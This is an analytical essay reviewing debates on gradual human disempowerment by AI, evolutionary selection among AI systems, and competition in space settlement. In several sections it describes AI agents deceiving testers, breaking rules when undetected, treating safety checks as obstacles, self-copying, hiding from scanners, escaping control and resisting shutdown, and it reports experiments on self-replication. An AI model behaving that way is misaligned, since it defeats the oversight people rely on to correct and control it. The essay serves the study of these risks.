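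Firms produce what people want because people have money to spend, and most people earn that money by working. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and pay has made up about 60% for over a century. Firms that let AI systems do the work and make the decisions would outcompete firms that didn't. People might also stop training for jobs they expected to lose, which would make replacing them even more attractive. As wages fell, firms would have less reason to produce what people want.

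Cultures have also depended on people, because ideas needed human minds to spread. Beliefs that ruined their followers therefore tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and respond to ideas, which might let harmful ones survive without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, an emotionally volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News stories about Sydney became training data, and other companies' models could later imitate it after a few lines of prompting. But people wrote those stories because Sydney fascinated them, so the example is weak evidence that ideas can spread without human interest.

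States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would resemble an oil state, with less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Human police and soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler needs at least some of them on his side. With automated forces, he might face neither limit, and better surveillance could stop protests before they began.

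Kulveit and colleagues conclude that a loss of human influence in one of these systems makes it harder to preserve in the others. Using one system to keep another in check may not prevent this. A government could, for example, tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them, so they would have even more reason to worry about who controlled it. If the state regulated harmful AI content, it would gain power over what voters heard. Companies, meanwhile, could spend their growing profits on lobbying against any limits.

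Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In the relative case, people could be richer than ever while having less and less say over the direction of the economy and the state. This might still be benign for a time, if people could live as they wished. In the absolute case, people couldn't afford food, land or energy, or couldn't resist a hostile state. Relative disempowerment could become absolute, because people without influence would have no way to prevent it.

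The claim about states has the best historical support. The record of oil states makes it plausible that governments would treat people worse if they stopped needing their citizens, but it doesn't show that an established democracy would collapse.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays named after the resource curse, the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people. They focus on the incentives of powerful people, who would earn more by investing in AI than in human workers. In their account, companies would first stop hiring juniors and then replace more senior staff, until even executives were unnecessary. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on whole systems drifting in a direction that nobody chose.

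Their remedies also differ. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes ordinary people more productive, and they want its ownership and control spread widely. Kulveit and colleagues expect most limits on AI influence to be stopgaps. Trammell and Patel go further and call it hopeless to keep labour essential forever, because the higher wages rise, the more profitable it becomes to replace workers. They are probably right, but a delay of even ten or twenty years could be valuable, because it would give voters longer to act while employers and governments still needed them.

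### Could voters fix the rules in advance?

Perhaps the best objection to these arguments is that people would see the danger coming. Voters in democracies have plenty of power now, and they could use it to secure a share of AI wealth before their work lost its value. *Let them eat Nvidia chips* argues that ordinary people are in serious trouble only if the change happens overnight, since otherwise governments will introduce redistribution along the way. Trammell and Patel think redistribution could become easier, because governments would no longer have to let people keep large rewards to encourage hard work, and because people tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

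Several policies could give everyone a claim on AI wealth. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the income. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect that governments will have to shift the main tax burden away from labour. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), they also consider a later stage, when autonomous AI systems absorb so many resources that taxing human consumption no longer raises enough revenue. They compare taxing these systems to harvesting, because taking more now leaves less to grow. The best tax rate therefore depends on how much people care about the future. Governments could collect this tax only if they still had power over the systems.

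Alaska shows that an advance commitment can last for decades but still be cut back. Its voters set up a fund for oil revenue in 1976, and the state has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend, and politicians have cut the payment when they wanted money for other things. Still, the dividend has survived, and voters who receive it have a strong reason to defend it.

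It is harder to know whether such rules would survive once voters had no leverage except their votes. Trammell and Patel answer that power can rest on the ability to destroy as well as to produce. Ordinary people might keep enough destructive power to demand a say, for instance because AI could make biological weapons easier to build. One *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replied in a comment that such weapons threaten people far more than they threaten a state run by machines. If the threat did work, it would also give the state a reason to confine people or reduce their numbers. The reply seems right, and in any case few people would want a democracy that relied on the threat of biological attacks.

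AI could also strengthen people's influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving each person an AI delegate that represents their interests and keeps up with faster decision-making. If everyone had a loyal and capable adviser, voters might notice that they were losing influence and organise in time to stop it. This would help much less if only companies and governments had the best advisers, or if each adviser pursued its client's private interests while the shared problem got worse.

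*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. Mass unemployment could interrupt that progress by causing unrest, reducing demand and leading governments to halt the building of data centres. Such a crisis could give people a chance to change course, but it could also bring someone to power who had no intention of sharing it.

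Even good domestic rules could fail because of competition between countries, since voters can decide how their own country shares its wealth but can't make other countries share theirs. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up economic gains to preserve human influence, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence. Trammell and Patel think the country that attracts the most capital could soon outgrow the rest of the world combined and threaten anyone who tried to impose sanctions on it.

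## Whether selection among AI systems would favour selfish ones

Ordinary people could lose their wages and influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. Selection could make this worse by making the systems selfish, by which Hendrycks means spreading their own kind or their influence at humans' expense. He argues that natural selection tends to produce selfishness and may come to dominate AI development. Boudry and Friederich replied that selection by human breeders does not tend to produce selfishness. In PNAS in 2026, Müller and colleagues warned that people might not control the selection of AI systems for long.

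### Hendrycks's argument

AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions fairly easily. Hendrycks expects many AI agents rather than one, because a company and an army want different things from them. New systems resemble old ones, and companies copy some systems more than others. But meeting the conditions doesn't establish very much, because web browsers, one of Hendrycks's own examples, meet them too. Google's Chrome spread, and Microsoft eventually dropped Internet Explorer for a browser built on the same technology, but browsers didn't become a threat to anyone.

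Being useful helps an AI system spread, but, more worryingly, so does merely seeming useful or being hard to remove. Suppose a company has one system that it could switch off in an afternoon and another that runs its payroll and holds its customer records. The second will probably last longer, even if it does its job worse.

Hendrycks's clearest example concerns the limits that companies put on their agents. A careful company tells its agent "don't break the law", while a less scrupulous rival tells its own "don't get caught breaking the law". The rival's agent can do everything the law-abiding agent can, and it can also break the law when doing so is useful and nobody is likely to notice. Even if it does this only rarely, it should outperform the law-abiding agent over time, and then other companies will copy it.

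The advantage of breaking the law selectively depends on enforcement. If a violation earns $100 and costs the owner $5,000 if detected, breaking the law pays only when the chance of detection is below 2%. An agent that often misjudged this chance would do worse than one that never broke the law. Better detection or heavier fines can shrink the advantage, but they may not remove it, because a very capable agent would be good at finding the few violations that are still safe.

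Hendrycks thinks competition has already weakened safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, a later program, learned chess by playing against itself, which made its choices much harder to explain. Large language models turned out to have abilities that their developers hadn't planned and sometimes discovered only after release. This history shows a real loss of transparency, but it is only modest evidence about competition, because developers adopted these methods for working far better, and a company with no rivals would probably have done the same.

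He relies mostly on animal examples to support the claim that selection produces selfishness. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner. This causes about a quarter of cub deaths. The lions needn't be malicious, since a gene that made a lion care for every cub would leave fewer copies of itself.

Animals also help one another, so Hendrycks asks whether the usual reasons would lead AI systems to help people. Reciprocity works only while people have something to offer, and he points out that people rarely cooperate with ravens. Under Hamilton's rule, kinship favours helping when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is relatedness, *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *c* is the cost to the helper. The relatedness between a person and an AI system is zero, so no benefit to the person is large enough. Two exact copies of a system would have an *r*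 of one, so kinship could make copies loyal to each other. Competition between groups favours groups whose members cooperate, but a group of AI systems would gain nothing by including people who couldn't contribute. Cooperation within a group also may not extend to outsiders, since chimpanzees that are kind to their own troop can be vicious to others.

Very capable AI systems might work out for themselves that they should treat people well. Hendrycks replies that this would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AI systems act on them. An AI system that decided to maximise total pleasure, for example, might replace people with machines that needed less space and energy to be happy. If each of the three conditions independently had a 70% chance of holding, the chance of all three would be about a third.

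He doesn't expect any single remedy to be enough. Developers can reward AI systems for better behaviour, although systems often find loopholes. In 1908 people in Paris gave a dog a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine, and it began pushing children in. Developers can also inspect a system's internal workings and build in something like a conscience that blocks harmful plans. Governments can regulate, and cooperative AI systems might form coalitions to stop others from dominating. Most of these remedies assume that people can still influence which systems succeed. His critics think people can, and that this undermines his reason for expecting selfishness.

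### Selection by breeders

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions cover any process in which some inherited variants spread faster than others, including dog breeding. But the evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from lions, cuckoos and other animals whose breeding nobody controlled. Selection can favour very different traits when people control the breeding. Many dogs are loyal to people, despite being unrelated to them, because people have bred from docile dogs and killed aggressive ones.

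To describe such differences, Boudry and Friederich use Godfrey-Smith's 2009 framework of Darwinian spaces. It places populations on several scales, such as how accurately their members copy themselves, whether small changes in a trait have small effects on fitness, and how much an individual's success depends on its own traits rather than luck. Populations range from textbook cases of Darwinian evolution to marginal ones, such as empires, which can outgrow their rivals without clearly reproducing.

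Boudry and Friederich think AI development is likely to be a marginal case of natural selection too. Engineers make large, deliberate changes to systems rather than relying on small random ones. Companies borrow ideas from rivals, so lines of descent mix. Most importantly, people choose which systems to release.

These departures from ordinary evolution don't all make selfishness less likely. Boudry and Friederich say that selection "loses traction" when improvements pass between lineages, but bacteria also pass genes between lineages, and this is a major reason antibiotic resistance spreads so fast. If one company found that a slightly dishonest sales agent earned more, its rivals could copy the method within weeks, long before descendants of the original agent took over the market. Deliberate redesign could be just as harmful if designers aim for profit and dishonesty is profitable.

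The reply depends mostly on who selects the AI systems and what they want. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction, and today's AI systems are domesticated in this sense. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out any that show signs of deceit or power-seeking. They add that domesticated doesn't mean safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry writes that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

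### Whether buyers reward safety

A company's choices depend partly on its competitors. One that would rather sell honest agents might have to sell dishonest ones to survive.

Boudry and Friederich reply that technologies have often become safer in competitive markets. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, who care a great deal about safety. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy generated, even counting its accidents, although some critics had expected competition to erode its safety standards.

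These examples show that competition doesn't always erode safety, but Hendrycks hadn't claimed that it always does. They are less useful as a guide to AI. Plane crashes harm the airline's own customers and everyone hears about them, so customers have a strong reason to avoid unsafe airlines. Buyers have much less reason to punish an AI company whose agents mostly harm other people or do harm that nobody can trace. Nuclear power is also better evidence for strict regulation than for competition, since many operators have been monopolies.

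Even in aviation, competition can make products less safe. Boeing was hurrying to match a new Airbus model when it developed the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, largely because of a flawed control system, and 346 people died. Regulators then grounded the plane, and the mistake cost Boeing billions of dollars. But an industry can learn from its accidents only if society survives them.

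Boudry and Friederich mention two other differences themselves. Engineers understand the main ways a reactor can fail, whereas a general AI system could do harm in many ways that nobody has thought of. Also, nobody fully understands how today's AI systems work inside. They reply that breeders managed for millennia without knowing about genes, although some of their potatoes turned out poisonous. The comparison is a bit too comforting, because an AI system, unlike a potato, might find out how it is being tested.

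### Breeding for intelligence

The possibility that AI systems could outwit their breeders is central to the PNAS paper. Müller and colleagues define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They think such systems may emerge soon and could cause a new major transition in evolution, a change on the scale of single cells joining to form animals and plants. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight such transitions in nearly four billion years.

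Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with domestic animals is falsely reassuring. In their view, breeders selected for traits such as fur colour or milk, which did not affect whether people could control the animals, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence, which is what gives people control over animals. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says in its announcement of the paper that selecting for intelligence will make AI systems more able and more likely to deceive people and escape. This account of breeding leaves out tameness, which breeders also selected for, but they have never tried to breed livestock that could outwit farmers.

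An AI system that is able to escape human control won't necessarily be inclined to. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the essay he later condensed into his PNAS commentary, points out that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. He's right that intelligence doesn't automatically bring a desire to dominate. But a chess program has no information about its operators or the computer it runs on, so getting better at chess doesn't help it resist control. Developers of AI agents also select for persistence, because customers want agents that get around obstacles. Such an agent might treat a safety check as one more obstacle, even if it had no desire for power.

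In their July reply, Müller and colleagues give another reason for concern that doesn't require AI systems to want anything. As the systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their outward behaviour, and tests may miss rare disasters. Suppose a system fails catastrophically once in a million tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks has only about a 1% chance of revealing this, but if the system then performs ten million tasks a day, it will fail this way about ten times a day.

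Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged by outward behaviour for thousands of years. They did, but one bad dog can do only limited damage. In Harris's model, where people decide which systems receive computing power, selection can work perfectly by their criteria and still end in catastrophe if a successful system can do unlimited harm.

### Many breeders

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone can copy and modify them. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that the domestication argument depends on an assumption of central control. They think selection among these open models looks more like ecology than animal husbandry, because users, hobbyists and competitors all do some of the selecting. Even if the original developer selects for docility, a social media platform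 may select for holding people's attention, and criminals may select for evading filters.

Boudry replies that selection by many people still isn't blind. Thousands of breeders produced the varieties of dogs and medieval crops without coordinating. He thinks that because people have different aims, AI systems are less likely to all become selfish, just as dogs didn't all become guard dogs. A criminal who breeds a harmful AI system is still a breeder, and the harm comes from his intentions, much as the harm from cigarettes comes partly from companies that made them more addictive.

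Boudry is right that selection by many breeders isn't blind, but breeders often produce traits they never wanted. Bulldogs, for example, have trouble breathing because breeders wanted flat faces. Similarly, a fraudster might choose an agent that slips past filters, and a busy manager might choose one that rarely asks permission. Both would unintentionally favour agents that are hard to stop. Variety among breeders protects people from such a trait only if some breeders have a reason to select against it.

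Boudry also objects to calling these systems selfish, which he compares to saying that poodles manipulate people into liking fluffy dogs. This is mostly a question of words, but the difference can matter in practice. Arresting the criminals behind a harmful system may solve the problem, but a system that copies itself could carry on without them.

### Whether selfishness has to build up slowly

An AI system that understood how people were testing it might behave well only during the tests. Boudry and Friederich reply that it would have no reason to do this unless it was already selfish, so the objection seems to assume what it's meant to prove. For selection to be truly Darwinian, they say, systems would have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without developers ever reacting effectively. They know of no compelling reason to expect this.

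Barnyard grass, a common weed, suggests that deception can evolve without prior selfishness. For centuries, rice farmers in Asia pulled it up by hand and tended to miss the plants that looked most like rice. Over generations, their weeding selected for this resemblance, and farmers now struggle to tell the seedlings of one form of the weed from rice. The plants didn't have to understand farming or want anything. Barnyard grass isn't domesticated, so this example doesn't settle what happens when people control reproduction, but such control is of little use against a trait that people can't see. A developer who removes every system that looks deceptive could likewise select for systems whose deception is harder to detect.

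Selfishness could also begin without selection. Training might happen to produce a deceptive system, or a customer might ask for one with an instruction such as "don't get caught". In the Price equation, the trait would enter through transmission, and selection could then make it common. Boudry and Friederich wouldn't call the result Darwinian without a gradual build-up, but it would be just as dangerous as a Darwinian one.

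How quickly a trait builds up still matters for prevention. Developers have many chances to notice a trait that takes hundreds of generations to emerge, but they may have only a few if it appears fully formed.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in an essay quoted by Boudry on AI and evolution that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures", not on whole systems that have to survive. A single AI product might also use dozens of models, each started for a brief task, with no lasting entity that could preserve itself.

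Boudry, drawing on Drexler, argues that language models only appear to deceive, just as they can appear to be in love, because their future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception works. *Instrumental succession*, a paper on the gradual transfer of agency to AI, similarly objects that much speculation about AI assumes advanced systems will behave like living organisms, especially humans.

Drexler gives a good reason to doubt that AI systems have anything like an animal's fear of death, but it's a weaker reason to doubt that deception could spread. Training strengthens whatever parameters earn high ratings. If raters sometimes prefer confident falsehoods to an honest "I don't know", parameters that produce them will persist. Companies also keep the models that customers like.

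Boudry's position here is hard to make consistent. He says in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that developers invariably respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models and selecting against it. If so, what gets passed on does depend on whether deception works, because developers can respond only to deception they notice.

### Antibiotics and computer viruses

AI systems would no longer be domesticated once they started copying themselves without human supervision. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if such systems competed for computing power and money over many generations, selection could produce agents that seek dominance and resist being switched off.

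Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that trying to contain such systems could make them hardier, as antibiotics have done with bacteria. Suppose a million copies of an AI system are loose on the internet, and ten happen to have a change that hides them from scanners. A clean-up that deletes 99.9% of the visible copies leaves about a thousand of those and all ten hidden ones, so the hidden share rises from one in a hundred thousand to about one in a hundred. If the survivors then multiply a thousandfold and the defenders repeat the clean-up, about nine in ten of the remaining copies are hidden.

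According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the paper recommends that human control over reproduction be "absolute and complete". That is the safest policy, but imperfect control can still work if people act early. If only a thousand copies are loose and one in a hundred thousand is hidden, there is about a 1% chance that at least one of them is hidden, so two or three clean-ups would probably remove them all. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once because a bacterium is unlikely to resist all of them by chance, and defenders could likewise combine unrelated methods. Both tactics would be less reliable against a system that could study the defences and redesign its copies, since it wouldn't have to rely on chance.

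Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or because somebody releases them on purpose. He accepts that they would be very hard to wipe out, given that smallpox is the only infectious human disease people have eradicated. But he expects a long arms race rather than a catastrophe. Computer viruses have been spreading for decades, and defenders have always updated their protection long before every computer was infected.

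The history of computer viruses is reassuring about fast copying, but not about fast copying combined with the ability to adapt. In their joint paper, Boudry and Friederich themselves list most viruses as a marginal case of evolution, because they copy themselves without mutating. Some do rewrite parts of their own code to avoid detection, but people write most new viruses, so defenders have mainly been competing with human programmers. A capable AI agent might work out another way in when its usual one is blocked, which a virus can't do.

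Boudry also observes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. One reason is that parasites need their hosts. A feral AI system would need computers and electricity, but it would need people only as long as people supplied these. It might therefore be more like a competitor than a parasite, and competitors can drive each other to extinction.

Boudry mentions that humans drove many large animals to extinction, which is an exception to his rule. He replies that those animals weren't very clever, whereas feral AI systems would have to compete with domesticated ones working for people. His optimism therefore depends on the domesticated systems staying loyal and roughly as capable as the feral ones. This seems plausible at first, because governments and large companies would have much more hardware.

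One of Boudry's readers added that feral animals keep many of the traits people bred into them. Feral dogs still wag their tails, and they are less hostile to people than wolves are. AI systems bred for docility might also remain fairly docile for some time after escaping. This would be less comforting if the first system to escape had been bred by criminals for hacking.

### What the two sides still dispute

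Boudry and his opponents in PNAS agree more than their tone suggests. Both distinguish breeding from blind selection, think blind selection among AI systems would be dangerous, and support strict limits on AI agents that copy themselves. Hendrycks goes further and thinks competition between companies may already be enough to favour selfish systems.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry disagree with Boudry mainly about how close uncontrolled evolution is. They think some current research, such as a self-modifying program called the Darwin Gödel Machine, is edging towards it. Boudry objects that people still choose the tests such programs have to pass. In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they broke into computers to do so. They accept that evolution didn't produce these abilities, but argue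 that the abilities could let uncontrolled evolution begin. That seems right, though the experiments don't show whether such systems could keep copying themselves while people were trying to stop them.

The PNAS paper also warned of a "Wuhan moment", a fear that KVAB (2026), the Belgian academy to which Steels belongs, describes as AI agents accidentally endangering the world before anyone can stop them. Boudry objected that the COVID-19 virus, unlike any AI system, came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time. The reply was that the comparison was about prevention: scientists knew how new diseases could reach humans, and governments could have regulated the risks more strictly. An accident of the kind KVAB describes wouldn't need millions of years of prior evolution, so Boudry's objection does little to rule it out.

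Some of the disagreement is about how to act under uncertainty. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say society should prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry replies that excessive caution also kills people. He cites governments that suspended a COVID vaccine over blood clots, although COVID itself caused far more of them. He concedes that catastrophic and irreversible risks may need a different standard. Preparing for the worst outcome that any expert fears seems too strict as a general rule, because almost every important technology has an expert who fears it.

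The two sides don't need to settle this to support a ban on releasing self-copying agents, which would have only minor downsides. Central control over all copying would have much larger ones. *Robot Evolution*, a 2021 paper on the ethics of robots that evolve, suggested building such robots only in one or a few reproduction centres, where people could test them, limit their numbers and shut down production. A robot factory is hard to hide, but anyone with enough hardware can copy an open model. Full control over copying would therefore probably end open models, and many people who would support a ban on self-copying agents would oppose that.

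The measurable thresholds Rana and Singh ask for might offer a compromise. Their proposed assessment would cover the whole system around a model, because a harmless model could become part of a set-up that copies and modifies agents. Regulators would still have to decide where to set the thresholds, which would revive the disagreement about how close the danger is.

Boudry and Friederich doubt that blind selection would shape the most intelligent AI systems for long, even if those systems escaped human control. Such systems could design their own successors, so they would have little reason to rely on trial and error. This is a reasonable objection to Hendrycks, but it gives humans little reassurance, since the systems might plan a future without them. It also assumes the systems would be free to follow their plans. If many were competing, each might have to make changes that none of them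 wanted, just to keep up.

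## Whether capable agents could keep competition from deciding the outcome

Unlike bacteria and moths, capable agents can foresee what competition is likely to do to them. An agent that didn't want to end up as a mindless worker could keep pace with its rivals for now and pursue what it cares about later. It could also agree on limits with them, or tie its interests to theirs so closely that they stopped being rivals. If any of this worked, the fastest-spreading agents wouldn't necessarily determine the future.

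### Racing now and spending later

Space may be the hardest place to restrain competition, because nobody owns the distant stars and no police force could catch a probe travelling close to the speed of light. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a race to settle space. Probes land at an "oasis" such as a star, build a colony there and launch more probes. Whoever lands first keeps the oasis. Hanson assumes that colonists want different things, that nobody can overrule them, and that the race lasts long enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

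At the front, an average of only one seed per colony survives to found another colony. If two survived, some colonists could launch earlier, with fewer seeds, and still maintain their numbers. They would pull ahead, and their descendants would become the new front. This would continue until colonists had no spare growth to trade for speed.

They would also put enormous resources into protecting each seed. Suppose only one plain seed in a trillion survives a flight. A seed that could travel twice as far at the same risk would survive that flight one time in a million, so it would be worth building even if it took almost a million times the resources.

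Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Colonists who fell behind would hurry to catch up instead of staying to build lasting civilisations. A lot of matter would survive because turning it into probes would take too long. More patient settlers might use it later, although Hanson admits that his model largely leaves out slower waves of colonists with different preferences. Slower waves would also be at a disadvantage, since one travelling at 79% of the first wave's speed covers only about half the volume in the same time.

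According to Assadi, Carl Shulman made the best-known reply in 2012, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano developed it a year later. Colonists who want to fill the universe with happy lives can race as hard as colonists who only want to expand, then start creating those lives when there is nothing left to claim. A probe has to carry a vast amount of information anyway, so instructions about what to do once expansion is over would add almost nothing to its weight. If they slowed a probe travelling at close to light speed by one part in a trillion, it would be less than four days late after ten billion light years.

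The reply depends on the race having an end. It has one because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, which makes the space that colonists can claim finite. If that space were infinite, even a difference of one part in a trillion would eventually decide the outcome. As unclaimed space runs out, burning a star for extra speed gains less, and patient colonists can stop while they still have plenty left.

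Selection also needs many generations. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, points out that Hanson's colonists make fairly short journeys, which gives selection many generations to act on. If each journey covered 100 light years, crossing a billion light years would take ten million generations, whereas probes aimed directly at distant galaxies might need only two or three. But the paper's own long-range model isn't designed for maximum speed, so colonists under competitive pressure might choose a different strategy.

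Christiano's version of the reply applies on Earth too. Suppose two investors start with equal wealth and earn the same return, but one spends 2% of his wealth each year while the other reinvests everything. After a century, the second has more than seven times as much as the first. Competition of this kind favours agents that care about the distant future, whether they want to help others or only themselves.

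### When waiting has a cost

Assadi mentions that the writer Brian Tomasik is more sceptical of this reply. One reason for scepticism is that many things people want can't be postponed. Parents who want to see their children grow up gain nothing from a plan to start enjoying life in a billion years. Even a mild preference for the present makes a big difference over long periods. Someone who values each year 1% less than the one before gives an event a thousand years away about 1/23,000 of the weight of the same event today. Competition would gradually take influence away from people with such a preference, who probably include almost everyone alive.

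Waiting also leaves less to enjoy if the race uses up the resources the winners were saving. Two patient groups that each burn half of every galaxy to keep up with each other may end up with equal shares of half as much. Both would gain from an agreement to slow down, but Carlsmith's locusts, which want only to grow, wouldn't sign one. In his talk on whether goodness can compete, he says they might also force everyone else into an arms race, because they would willingly put everything into weapons.

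Waiting has a third drawback if winning requires doing harm. The fastest way to expand might involve creating billions of miserable workers. An agent that wanted to prevent suffering could copy this strategy, but it would then be causing suffering itself. An agent therefore loses least by waiting if it cares only about the final result and can reach it with resources that survive the race.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

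Christiano (2019) generalized the idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He supposes that whatever an AI system with bad goals could do to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could do something equivalent and gain about as much "flexible influence", meaning power they can use later for whatever they turn out to want.

The name comes from a proof about games in which an extra move never hurts the player who makes it. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any move and then use that strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy.

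If the assumption held exactly, people who started with 90% of the world's resources could expect to keep about 90% of the influence, however ruthless the owners of the other 10% were. This would be a strong reason to doubt that competition must eliminate good values, but it wouldn't guarantee a good future, because patient fanatics would also keep whatever they started with.

AI systems could compete on people's behalf, running companies and fighting wars for people who would be worse at both. Carlsmith compares this to parents hiring a security guard. The guard does the work, but the purpose of the work comes from the parents' care for their children. Carlsmith thinks biological humans have no hope of remaining competitive workers in the long run, but that human values might still compete.

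He also lists ways the assumption could fail even if AI systems served their owners perfectly. A person who won't lie or steal can't copy a strategy that requires it. People who want to protect fragile human bodies have a weakness that their enemies can attack. An agent that doesn't mind what its successors value can skip checking their values. Some bad ideas may be more persuasive than good ones, or a reckless agent may get ahead while a careful one is still thinking, even if the reckless one would regret its choices on reflection. Some of these disadvantages may be small, but even a small one matters if competition lasts long enough.

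In the discussion below Christiano's essay, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, argued that people might be unable to copy a good strategy because they couldn't understand it. An AI system that lets people correct it will go along with at least some of their mistakes. A rival that ignores people and pursues its goal won't be held back by them. Dai saw a basic tension between keeping an AI system under human control and letting it compete.

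Christiano replied that people needn't understand the strategy. They could ask the AI system for something general, such as making money while keeping them in control of it, and leave the method to the system. This seems a good answer if the system can be trusted to recognise when its owners are losing control, but that is much harder to check than whether it made money.

In his essay, Christiano also allowed that some AI systems might care more about the distant future than people do. He thought this might give them a one-time advantage, after which the shares would hold steady. Dai replied that even a one-time loss could mean losing much of the future's potential value. Christiano also worried that people would hand resources to badly designed systems because it seemed like a good idea at the time. He presented strategy-stealing as an assumption made for the sake of argument, and agreed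 that researchers could also treat it as a goal.

### Keeping goals unchanged

An agent that plans to wait a billion years needs its goals to stay the same for that long. Simple copying errors are easy to prevent. Suppose a computer misreads one bit in a million. If it stores three copies and uses the majority value, it gets a bit wrong only about three times in a trillion. With five copies, the error rate falls to about one in 10^17, so copying errors would give selection almost no new variation to act on.

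Assadi thinks that AI systems could preserve values much better than books or human institutions do. Readers can't ask a book what its author meant, and people die and leave their positions to successors who disagree with them. An AI system wouldn't have to age. It could answer questions about its instructions and return to a saved version of itself if its goals began to drift.

But goals can change without any copying error. Bostrom points out that agents also change by learning, gaining new abilities, exchanging mental modules and hearing new ideas. We can't predict what an agent or its copy will become after a century of experience just by checking that the two are identical at the start. He thinks preventing every unwanted change might require a completely static society in which nobody could experiment, and he considers such a society undesirable in itself.

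Staying competitive makes it harder for an agent to preserve its goals, because it has to keep upgrading itself. If each upgrade has a one in a thousand chance of changing the agent's goals without anyone noticing, the chance that they are still intact after a thousand upgrades is only about 37%. An agent that refused to upgrade would keep its goals but might lose its influence. This trade-off would disappear once technology stopped improving, so goals may be most at risk while agents are still changing quickly.

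Preserving goals also isn't enough if some people already want to make many copies of themselves, as Bostrom expects. Perfect copying would preserve their goals too, and those goals would spread. He therefore thinks preventing dangerous variants can only supplement efforts to change which variants succeed.

### Bostrom's case for a singleton

Hanson argues in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) that our descendants' behaviour at the frontier depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. In nature, genes cooperate within a body and animals within a group, but nothing coordinates life as a whole. Bostrom thinks agents who wanted to control their own evolution would need to coordinate on the largest scale.

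He proposes taxing the activities that threaten to displace eudaemonic agents, such as outsourcing one's thinking, and using the money to subsidise minds that keep consciousness and worthwhile activities. He prefers this to a ban because a tax would still allow outsourcing where it is most useful. Suppose that single-minded agents earn 100 each, that eudaemonic agents, who make time for friendship and art, earn 90, and that income determines how many copies an agent can afford. If the two kinds are equally numerous, a 5% tax on the single-minded agents funds a subsidy of 5 for each eudaemonic agent. Both kinds end up with 95, so neither spreads faster. If nine agents in ten were eudaemonic, the tax would have to be 9%, because fewer taxpayers would be supporting more recipients.

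A policy like this could work within one country and still fail because of competition with others. In the example, the country with equal numbers of each kind earns an average of 95 per agent, while a neighbour with only single-minded agents earns 100. If populations grow in proportion to income, the neighbour doubles its size relative to the first country in about 14 rounds of copying. The first country might also foresee this and abandon its subsidy long before it happened.

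From this Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single highest decision-making power, could control evolution in the long run. It would have no outside competitors to punish it for being inefficient. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a very powerful AI system, a stable alliance, or even a moral code that nearly everyone followed and that included its own enforcement. It wouldn't have to interfere much in most people's lives.

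If a war ended in the kind of permanent alliance Bostrom imagines, the winning side would in effect be a singleton. It would still have to stop new rivals from arising among its members, so it would probably need taxes and prohibitions like those Bostrom proposes.

Space again makes enforcement difficult, since a government on Earth couldn't correct a distant colony for millions of years. Bostrom suggests giving every colonist a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws, including a law that its descendants must share this desire. He expects better technology to push the chance of defection towards zero. But if the number of colonists doubled each generation, the chance per colonist would have to fall by more than half each time for defections to become rarer. Bostrom also suggests delaying distant settlement until the technology is very reliable, which might be easier.

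Bostrom's conclusion seems too strong if some places are easy to defend. A country or galaxy that outsiders couldn't conquer could survive despite being inefficient, without ruling anyone else. Assadi allows for this possibility.

### Three ways out

In an evolutionary future, competition pushes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi thinks such a future might be avoidable with a world government, strong multilateral coordination or a strong defensive advantage.

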